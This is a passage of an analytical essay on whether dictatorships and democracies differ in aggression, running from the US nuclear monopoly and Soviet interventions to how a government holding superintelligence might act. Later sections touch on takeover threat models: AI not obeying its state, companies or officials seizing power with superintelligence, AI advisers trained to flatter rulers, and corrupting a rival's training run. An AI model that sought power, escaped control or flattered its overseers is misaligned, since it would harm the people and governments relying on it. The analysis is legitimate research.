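From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Several prominent people wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country that wasn't a firm ally to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, urged the Western powers to force a settlement on Moscow before it had the bomb.

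President Harry Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. In August 1950 his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A few days later, Truman told Americans that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

The American nuclear monopoly was of limited military use. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in the middle of 1948. It kept them in parts, and about 40 men needed some two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army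 from advancing into Western Europe.

The Soviet army was therefore an effective deterrent even without an atomic bomb. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro excludes these years from the period of American dominance because the Soviet Union had clear superiority on land in Europe and Asia. So Truman's restraint is weak evidence of how a democracy with no effective opponent would behave.

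Some of the limits on American power were choices, so they are some evidence of what the American government wanted. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Technical problems slowed bomb production, but a government preparing to exploit its nuclear monopoly would probably have treated them as an emergency. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, their intelligence agencies still considered 1953 the most likely date.

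When Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, the American military governor, General Lucius Clay, proposed sending an armed convoy. Truman chose to supply the city by air instead, and Stalin did not shoot down the planes. Each leader thus avoided the step most likely to start a war.

No dictator has ever held a nuclear monopoly, so there is no case to compare with Truman's. Stalin might well have used one more aggressively than Truman did, but the evidence for that has to come from his behaviour in other circumstances.

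### The Soviet Union inside its own bloc

The Soviet Union after Stalin is a standard example of a machine, and its collective leadership twice invaded an ally. It faced little danger of Western intervention in Eastern Europe, and its opponents there were small countries with Soviet troops on their territory or at their borders.

In late October 1956, an uprising in Hungary brought the reformist communist Imre Nagy to power. On 30 October the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, agreed to seek a peaceful solution and was ready to discuss withdrawing Soviet troops. The next day it decided to invade. According to notes from the meeting, Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would look like weakness and encourage the West, which had just attacked Egypt. Anastas Mikoyan, who had spent much of the crisis in Budapest, objected when he returned to Moscow but could not reverse the decision.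 About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died.

In 1968 the leaders took much longer. They debated Alexander Dubček's reforms in Czechoslovakia for months and held several rounds of talks with him before they sent in about 200,000 Soviet and allied troops on the night of 20 August. The Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks. The Correlates of War Project lists the invasion of Hungary as an interstate war but not the invasion of Czechoslovakia, because so few people died in Czechoslovakia.

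A machine's officials are supposed to fear the damage from a war, but in these cases they were more afraid of doing nothing, since reform might spread to other communist countries. According to Zdeněk Mlynář, a Czechoslovak reformer who heard the story second-hand, Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader in 1968, later told a Czechoslovak official that he would probably have lost his post if he had not voted for the invasion. If the account is true, the people who could remove Brezhnev pushed him towards force.

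The same leaders were more cautious when they expected a fight. In October 1956, days before the Hungarian uprising, they flew to Warsaw and moved troops towards the city to stop Władysław Gomułka from becoming party leader. They accepted him after it became clear that Polish forces might resist. Khrushchev told colleagues afterwards that it would be easy to find a reason for an armed conflict with Poland, but hard to end one. Stalin's record includes similar differences:

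| Target | Soviet leadership | Likely resistance | What the leadership did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 1940 | Stalin | Almost none | Occupied and annexed them |
| Yugoslavia, 1948–1953 | Stalin | A long guerrilla war | Threatened but did not invade |
| Poland, October 1956 | Collective | Fighting with Polish forces | Moved troops, then compromised |
| Hungary, November 1956 | Collective | Some fighting, but no Western help | Invaded |
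| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Collective | Almost none | Invaded |

In these five cases, the strength of the likely resistance predicts an invasion better than the type of regime does. But five cases are too few to settle much, and they also differed in other ways. Gomułka, for example, promised to keep Poland in the Soviet alliance, which gave Moscow less reason to invade.

Stalin and his successors also had different aims. Stalin abolished the Baltic states and deported tens of thousands of their people. His successors replaced the Hungarian and Czechoslovak governments but kept both countries in existence. The collective leadership may have been more moderate, or Stalin may have already taken what he wanted and left his successors an empire to hold.

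### The United States after the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only great power, which political scientists call unipolarity. In 2010 the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that this arrangement would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a contest for world leadership, so none would start one. The United States could also settle disputes among other states, and weak states would find siding with it safer than opposing it.

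Monteiro pointed out that the United States itself had hardly been at peace. It fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and by his count was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. He compared this with the record of great powers in earlier periods:

| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great powers' years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
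| New wars per great power per year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |

Monteiro attributes the change to the loss of rival patrons. During the Cold War, an American threat to a small state could bring in the Soviet Union, which made both superpowers careful. Without a patron, a small state that defies the United States has to give in or arm itself. It may arm because it can't be sure the United States will leave it alone, and the United States may then attack to stop it. He thinks this can happen even if the United States only wants to preserve the existing order.

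Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". This criticism is largely fair, because those two wars account for 11 of the 13 years. Both soon became campaigns against insurgents in support of recognized governments, and Wohlforth doubts that the distribution of power explains them. He adds that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record by almost every other measure, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one.

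Monteiro and Wohlforth are partly answering different questions. A world with one dominant state can have few wars, most of them fought by that state. Monteiro's count is more relevant for predicting what an unrestrained state will do, but his comparison exaggerates the change. His Cold War figure of 16% averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which was seldom in an interstate war. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, or 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989. By that count, its share of years at war roughly doubled after the Cold War, from about 30% to 59%. Wohlforth himself, introducing a later roundtable with Layne, Taliaferro and colleagues (2015) on Monteiro's work, asked why the United States had been so prone to use force since the Soviet collapse.

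Monteiro finds the record especially puzzling because the United States is a democracy, and democracies are expected to settle disputes peacefully, or at least to fight short wars that they expect to win. Selectorate theory can explain part of the record, because the long insurgencies surprised American leaders, who had good reason to expect quick victories. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat.

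The United States still faced limits on its power. Monteiro lists eight other countries with nuclear weapons and argues that each could deter an American attack. None of the four wars was against these countries. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul, and the two governments negotiated. Monteiro also says his theory would not apply to a state that could control how all others behaved abroad, because there would no longer be a system of independent states.

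*The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks 2023) argues that the world is still unipolar, partly because other countries can't match American power by joining together. If so, the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran in 2026 also show how a state behaves when no opponent can stop it. Wohlforth had hoped that Washington would learn from Iraq to avoid such interventions, as it once had from Korea and Vietnam. If it did learn this, the effect seems to have worn off within 15 years.

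### Nuclear technology and personalist rulers

The historical cases include too few personalist rulers to compare them with other rulers. *When personalism matters* (2024) makes this comparison statistically, but for the much smaller advantage of nuclear latency. Latency means having the technology to produce material for a bomb without having built one. A country with this technology may be safer from attack because it could build a bomb during a long war or soon after one.

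The study combines data on nuclear facilities with Weeks's index of personal rule, and covers directed pairs of states, year by year, from 1945 to 2000. A state counts as latent if it runs at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In an average pair, latency raised a state's estimated chance of starting a dispute in a given year by about 40%, from 0.015% to 0.021%. Other states were also less likely to start disputes with a latent state, so the technology may offer some protection.

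The increase was concentrated among personalist rulers. Latency had a statistically detectable effect only where a ruler scored above about 0.66 on the index. Voters and party officials may have kept other leaders from exploiting their extra safety. Earlier research cited in the study found that a leader's hawkishness did not affect how often latent states started disputes. This is some evidence that the lack of constraints matters more than the ruler's temperament.

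This result is fragile. The threshold of 0.66 depends on a lenient standard of statistical significance, and in one alternative model the interaction between latency and personal rule narrowly misses even that standard. Only about 30 countries have ever had the technology, so the evidence on personalist rulers must come from a handful of them. These rulers were also more likely to seek nuclear technology. A dictator may acquire it because he already plans to challenge his neighbours, and those plans would then explain both the technology and the disputes.

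### Did regime type still matter?

Regime type did not reliably predict whether a government would attack a very weak opponent. Elected governments in Britain, France and the United States attacked such opponents, and so did a collective leadership in the Soviet Union. These governments held back more often when the other side could hurt them. This fits the view that constrained leaders avoid wars mainly because they and their supporters fear what they could lose.

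But these cases are a biased sample, because historians pay more attention to invasions that happened than to ones that didn't. The United States could have conquered Canada for most of the twentieth century, but it didn't try. Shared democracy may be the reason, or the two countries may have had nothing worth fighting over.

The nuclear study, in which only personalist rulers took advantage of greater safety, seems to conflict with the historical cases. The size of the advantage may explain the difference. Latency makes retaliation somewhat less likely but leaves most of the dangers of war in place, so a leader who answers to others still has good reason to be careful. The attackers at Omdurman and in Prague faced hardly any danger. The gap between personalist rulers and other leaders might therefore widen when resistance falls modestly and narrow when it almost disappears. Nobody has tested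 this directly, and a good test would need personalist rulers with superiority like Kitchener's, which very few have had since 1945.

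## What superintelligence would change for each kind of regime

Superintelligence might give one government the kind of military superiority that Kitchener had in Sudan, but over every other state at once. People who write about AI have argued about this possibility for more than a decade, but they have rarely distinguished between kinds of dictatorship. Any prediction of how a machine or boss regime would use such power therefore has to be based on why the two behaved differently in the past.

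### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a lead so large that its holder could overcome all opponents combined. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing intelligent machines. If each generation built a better one, the first project to start the process might soon be far ahead of everyone else.

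Bostrom asked why the United States had not used its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to take control of the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarizes the answer in his book. Leaders hesitate to risk everything, even when the odds favour them. A group that sets out to dominate others may also split, because each faction fears that its partners will turn on it next. The human cost of bombing 20 Soviet cities would also have been appalling. An AI acting for itself would have few such worries. A state with human leaders would still have some of them, but the human cost would no longer deter it if it could disarm every other country without killing anyone.

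Bostrom separated the ability to dominate the world from the willingness to do it. Pimpale thinks willingness belongs in the definition of an advantage, since a weapon that a government would never use gives it no real advantage. A terrorist group might accept a disease that killed 99% of people, for example, but a democracy wouldn't. On either definition, research on regimes can help only with judging willingness.

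Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and connected it to dictatorship. His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligence could bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world, and argues that the United States and its allies must therefore build it first.

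Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. Most of his evidence concerns how they treat people under their own rule, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the repression of Hong Kong. But a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad, as many of the machines in Weeks's data were, and Aschenbrenner doesn't distinguish between kinds of authoritarian government. In his own example, the 1991 Gulf War, the winning coalition could have marched on Baghdad but chose to stop.

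Since 2025, much of the debate has been about whether rivals would let anyone get so far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others with drones or cyberweapons but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while one with a "strategic monopoly" could disarm nuclear powers too.

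All predictions about how a regime would use superintelligence rest on the large assumption that the AI would obey the state. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a government that let AI improve itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* also raises the possibility that the companies building superintelligence could use it to seize power themselves. If the AI pursued its own goals, constraints on a dictator, such as a politburo's power to remove its general secretary, would hardly matter.

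### A leader with little to fear

A simple model shows how an overwhelming lead could change a leader's decision. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A leader attacks if

$$pV - c - (1-p)aD > 0$$

where $p$ is his chance of winning, $V$ the value to him of what he would gain, $c$ his cost of fighting, $a$ the chance that people at home punish him for a defeat, and $D$ what he loses if they do. $D$ is 20 for both leaders.

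| | Boss | Machine leader |
|---|---|---|
| Value of gains, $V$ | 12 | 8 |
| Cost of fighting, $c$ | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of punishment after defeat, $a$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Net benefit of attacking at $p$ = 0.5 | 1 | −9 |
| Net benefit at $p$ = 0.99, with $c$ = 0.1 for both | 11.7 | 7.6 |

At even odds, the boss attacks and the machine leader doesn't, mainly because the expected loss from punishment is 9 for the machine leader (0.5 × 0.9 × 20) and only 2 for the boss. When each has a 99% chance of winning and the war itself would do them almost no harm, those expected losses fall to 0.18 and 0.04, and both attack.

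With an overwhelming lead, leaders no longer have to fear defeat, so whether they go to war depends almost entirely on what they want. At even odds, a machine leader needs a prize worth more than 26 to go to war, and a boss needs one worth more than 10. With the overwhelming lead, a prize worth 0.3 is enough for either.

A leader this strong would therefore attack even for small gains, but conquest would often gain him nothing he values, or even make him worse off. If Norway could conquer Sweden without losses or expense, it probably still wouldn't, because Norwegians have no use for Sweden as a province. A leader may also think conquest is wrong, or prefer a trading partner to a resentful population.

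In the model, regime type matters most when a state has a moderate advantage. With the original costs of fighting, the boss attacks once his chance of winning passes 44%, while the machine leader waits until it passes 85%, so a state with a 70% chance of winning goes to war only under the boss. This could reconcile the study of nuclear latency with the historical cases of weak resistance, but the fit proves little because the model's numbers are invented and different ones would move the thresholds.

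Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state get its way with almost no losses. A state with a merely decisive advantage is sure to win, but it might lose valuable trade, divert resources from its own growth or suffer a few nuclear strikes. In the model, its $p$ is close to 1, but its $c$ could still be large enough to restrain a leader.

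### What would happen to the old causes of aggression

Accountability would restrain leaders much less, because a leader who can't lose a war has little reason to fear being punished for losing one. It would still work if people at home punished leaders for starting a war of conquest, whether or not they won. Suppose a machine leader expects a 50% chance that his colleagues will remove him for any attack, even a successful one. His expected loss from being removed is 10, more than the 7.6 he would gain by attacking, so he stays at peace.

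Few domestic audiences have objected to conquest itself, and neither British voters in 1898 nor the Soviet Politburo in 1968 did. But attitudes to conquest may have changed since the colonial era, so such an audience could exist.

Weeks argues that juntas are warlike because officers trust force and tend to think that waiting is dangerous. An overwhelming lead would give the civilian leaders of machine regimes good reason to trust force just as much, so the two kinds of regime should differ less in their willingness to fight. The officers' sense of threat would fade only if the lead were secure. As long as another country might catch up, that sense of threat could grow, and the officers would have a better argument for attacking than they usually do.

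The selection of leaders would still matter, probably more than it does now, because so much would depend on what the leader wants. The evidence that bosses are unusually violent men is weak, but the average boss is a poor guide when only one ruler has the advantage and nobody can replace him if he turns out to be a Stalin. A machine's officials can pass over a reckless candidate, which would protect other countries too, provided they did so before he took control of the AI. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent, so they might not get another chance.

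Of the causes of war, bad information is the one whose effect superintelligence could reverse. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it might tell a ruler what his generals are afraid to say. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps suggests that advanced AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. Better forecasts might have kept Putin from invading Ukraine in 2022. But if a ruler had an overwhelming lead, an accurate forecast would show that he would win easily, which would encourage him to start wars that accurate information used to discourage.

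A ruler could also make his AI adviser unreliable by having engineers train it to agree with him, or by letting frightened officials supply its data, and he might then misjudge how far ahead he is. Suppose a machine leader expects a war with almost no costs and a 99% chance of winning, but actually faces ordinary costs and even odds. He thinks he will gain 7.6, when his expected result is a loss of 9. A ruler with superintelligence who wrongly believed in a foreign plot, as Saddam Hussein did in 1990, could attack the supposed plotters themselves instead of a small neighbour.

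### When a ruler no longer needs people

Every dictator so far has needed people to collect taxes, arrest opponents and fight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that these people can abandon or overthrow a ruler, and that they would lose this power if loyal AI systems did their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even autocrats have had to look after their subjects to some extent because they depended on them, and that AI could end that dependence. States that don't need to tax their citizens are a partial precedent. People there take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

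AI could turn a machine regime into a boss regime without anyone changing the party's rules. If an AI system that obeyed only Khrushchev had monitored his colleagues' telephone calls and commanded his guards in 1964, their plot to remove him would probably have failed, or they would never have dared to try.

In the model, a machine leader attacks once his chance of winning passes 85%. If AI lowers his chance of being punished after a defeat from 90% to 20%, the same as the boss's, that threshold falls to 67%. He is still more careful than the boss, because he wants less from other countries and bears more of the burden of fighting. His successor might be less careful, since colleagues who can't remove a leader may also have no say in who replaces him.

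A junta could become a strongman regime in the same way. Its officers can remove a president because troops follow their orders, but robots might follow only the president's. Juntas and strongmen start disputes at fairly similar rates in Weeks's and Kim's figures. If those figures are a guide, this change would probably affect international aggression less than the change from machine to boss.

Bosses and strongmen already face little domestic restraint, but an obedient robot army would make them safer from their own guards. This would remove the motive for war that Debs and Goemans stress, which is a ruler's fear that a concession will bring him down. A ruler with an overwhelming lead, though, would seldom need to concede anything anyway.

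Elections might not prevent the same thing in a democracy. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gives the example of an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who runs the first superintelligence project and decides to seize power. The AI could defeat any troops the president sent, and Congress could do even less. A commenter on the article replied that dozens of rival projects are under way, that people inside an organization often leak or defect when their superiors grab power illegitimately, and that data centres need electricity and staff from the country around them. These are good reasons to expect resistance at first, but they become weaker as robots come to run the power stations and do the staff's work, and as the leading project pulls ahead of the others.

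*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Autonomous AI systems could cross borders, break laws and encourage sedition, and secret police could not frighten them into confessing. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The first part of this argument challenges the assumption that AI will obey the ruler. That challenge may well be right, but a ruler also couldn't use disobedient AI to conquer his neighbours.

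Even obedient AI could be dangerous to a ruler. An insider could hide instructions in a military system, or hackers could take it over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies may make coups more likely for such reasons. Officials could also defend their position while the ruler still needs them. A politburo might insist that the AI use force only when several members order it together, and a legislature might require it to refuse illegal orders.

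### Surrender without a fight

A country that is almost certain to lose a war has little reason to fight one. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities a state can reveal from those it has to keep secret. If a government can show its superiority, as nuclear powers do, a threat may be enough. It could even impose its terms through a treaty that restricts everyone else's AI. But if rivals could neutralize a weapon once they knew about it, the government can't threaten them with it and has to use it by surprise.

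A state whose superiority was obvious could dominate the world while the data showed almost no conflict. The Correlates of War Project would record no dispute if governments gave way before anyone threatened them, and no war if an occupation was bloodless. A researcher who judged a boss regime and a machine regime by the wars they started might conclude that both were peaceful.

Regimes could still differ in what they demanded and in how they treated those who submitted, as Stalin and his successors differed in their dealings with Eastern Europe. This difference may matter more to the people affected than whether there was any fighting.

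Governments would also be reluctant to submit to a state whose promises they didn't believe. Delaney doubts that the United States could convince China in advance that it would not overthrow the Chinese government, because nobody could hold the United States to its word once it had a decisive advantage. A partial solution would be to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard. A personalist ruler would find it even harder to reassure other states, since nobody at home could hold him to a promise either. They might therefore try harder to stop him before he gained a decisive advantage.

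### Striking before others catch up

Even a leader who wants nothing from other countries may attack to keep his lead. In the model, a machine leader with the 99% chance of winning, small losses from fighting and nothing to gain ($V$ = 0) would lose about 0.3 on average by attacking, so he stays at peace. But if leaving his rivals alone carries a 10% chance that one of them will catch up and do him harm worth 20, he expects to lose 2 by staying at peace, so he attacks.

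Some Americans reasoned like this about the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. President Dwight Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Hendrycks and colleagues add that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A government that could disable a rival's laboratories without killing anyone would not have Eisenhower's reason for holding back.

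In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks. They think such a war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The state with the monopoly has the better chance of winning. It also has a reason to hurry, according to Pimpale, because its rivals may catch up while it waits for a safer or more complete advantage.

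Even accountable leaders without ambition could have this motive. A careless foreign project might produce an AI that nobody controls, so voters and party officials could sincerely believe that shutting the project down would protect everyone. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls using a well-behaved AI to halt all competing projects a "pivotal act". If Schramm is right that liberal democracies are especially ready to attack personalist dictators, a democracy with a decisive advantage might be most easily persuaded to shut down a foreign project when it belonged to a boss.

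Preventive action can also be limited. A machine regime that only wants to stay ahead might destroy some data centres and withdraw, whereas a boss who wants his neighbour's territory might use the same danger as an excuse to take it. But if the threat of new projects never goes away, the leading state may have to keep inspecting and disabling other countries' laboratories indefinitely, which would end much of their independence even if its leader had modest aims.

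### Sabotage before the project succeeds

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let matters get this far. A state close to a strategic monopoly threatens everyone else's survival whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it, so other great powers have reason to sabotage its AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

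A government could start by secretly sabotaging a rival's AI project. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and insiders or hackers could then corrupt a training run so that the finished AI performed badly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, the government could openly attack the data centres' power plants and cooling systems, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Underground data centres might survive the missiles, but they can take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still reach them.

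This kind of deterrence should restrain a boss about as well as a machine leader, because it works by making the project fail, whether or not anyone at home can punish the ruler. Regime type matters more if the saboteur has to back its threats with a risk of war. A boss who expects to survive a war may continue the project anyway, and his subordinates may not tell him how vulnerable it is.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each, taking an American project and Chinese saboteurs as the example.

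| Claim | Estimated probability, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the claims gives about 25%. The result depends heavily on the estimates, and someone who put each claim at 80% would get 51%. But an argument can be plausible at every step and still be more likely than not to fail somewhere.

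The weakest step is probably the decision to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that no obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could also prevent the attack. On the lack of a threshold, Delaney replies that uncertainty can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is surely more careful than it would be if it knew that NATO never would. A government can also use cyberattacks to show how worried it is before it turns to missiles.

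Ambiguous threats can restrain an ambitious state, but they can also lead to war by mistake. A state that fired missiles at a rival's data centre would count as the initiator in conflict data, even if the rival had been months away from dominating the world. If the attacker had mistaken an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance, it would have attacked another great power without good reason.

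### Nuclear weapons and short leads

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI won't end the nuclear powers' ability to destroy one another. An attacker would have to disable a rival's arsenal almost completely, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could deploy decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy similarly argue that AI can give a country only limited dominance as long as its rivals can strike back after an attack.

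An attacker would need near-perfect reliability to disable every warhead. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of disabling each of 300 warheads, independently of the others. Three would survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 5% ($0.99^{300}$). Delaney thinks dozens might survive an attempt by an early superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve these problems, with sensors that can find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that disable launchers, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Pimpale (2026) also thinks, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position in between, arguing that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner time to find better ways to protect it, but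 that an owner without comparable AI will eventually be unable to do so. Fearon's argument is convincing for the first years of a lead but harder to rely on for decades, because it depends on defenders continuing to find answers to weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

If nuclear deterrence only partly worked, regime type would matter again. Suppose a leader in the model has a 99% chance of winning, but a few surviving warheads would do him 10 units of harm even if he won. The boss still gains 1.8 by attacking, while the machine leader loses 2.3. The real gap could be wider, because a boss who cares little about his own cities would count the harm as less than 10. Pimpale also thinks that threatening to retaliate against cities may not deter such a dictator.

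Fear of losing a deterrent could itself make war more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects that nuclear states confident they could strike back after an attack will be less likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. States without that confidence may take more risks. A leading state could therefore provoke a nuclear war by appearing close to a disarming strike, even if it did not intend to launch one.

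Nuclear weapons also leave most of the world unprotected, because only nine countries have them. A state with subnuclear dominance could do much as it liked with countries that lack them, except those that another nuclear power was willing to defend.

The lead may be too small or too brief for any of this. Pimpale expects that getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it will take months or years with current methods, which would give several projects time to advance together. Rivals can also steal models they can't build themselves, and in 2024 Aschenbrenner considered it trivially easy for China to infiltrate American laboratories. Stolen models would help less if the thief had too few chips to run them. Even the leader would need time to turn designs into weapons, build them in large numbers and train its forces to use them.

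With only a small or brief lead, a government would still face resistance, and the older evidence about dictatorships would apply more directly. In the model, a boss with a moderate advantage goes to war, while a machine leader with the same advantage doesn't. But leaders act on the advantage they think they have. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting the first state to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead encourages an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, so that it could withstand a period of being behind. A rival that knew this would have less to gain from attacking early, but a boss might attack anyway if his officials had assured him that his lead was decisive.
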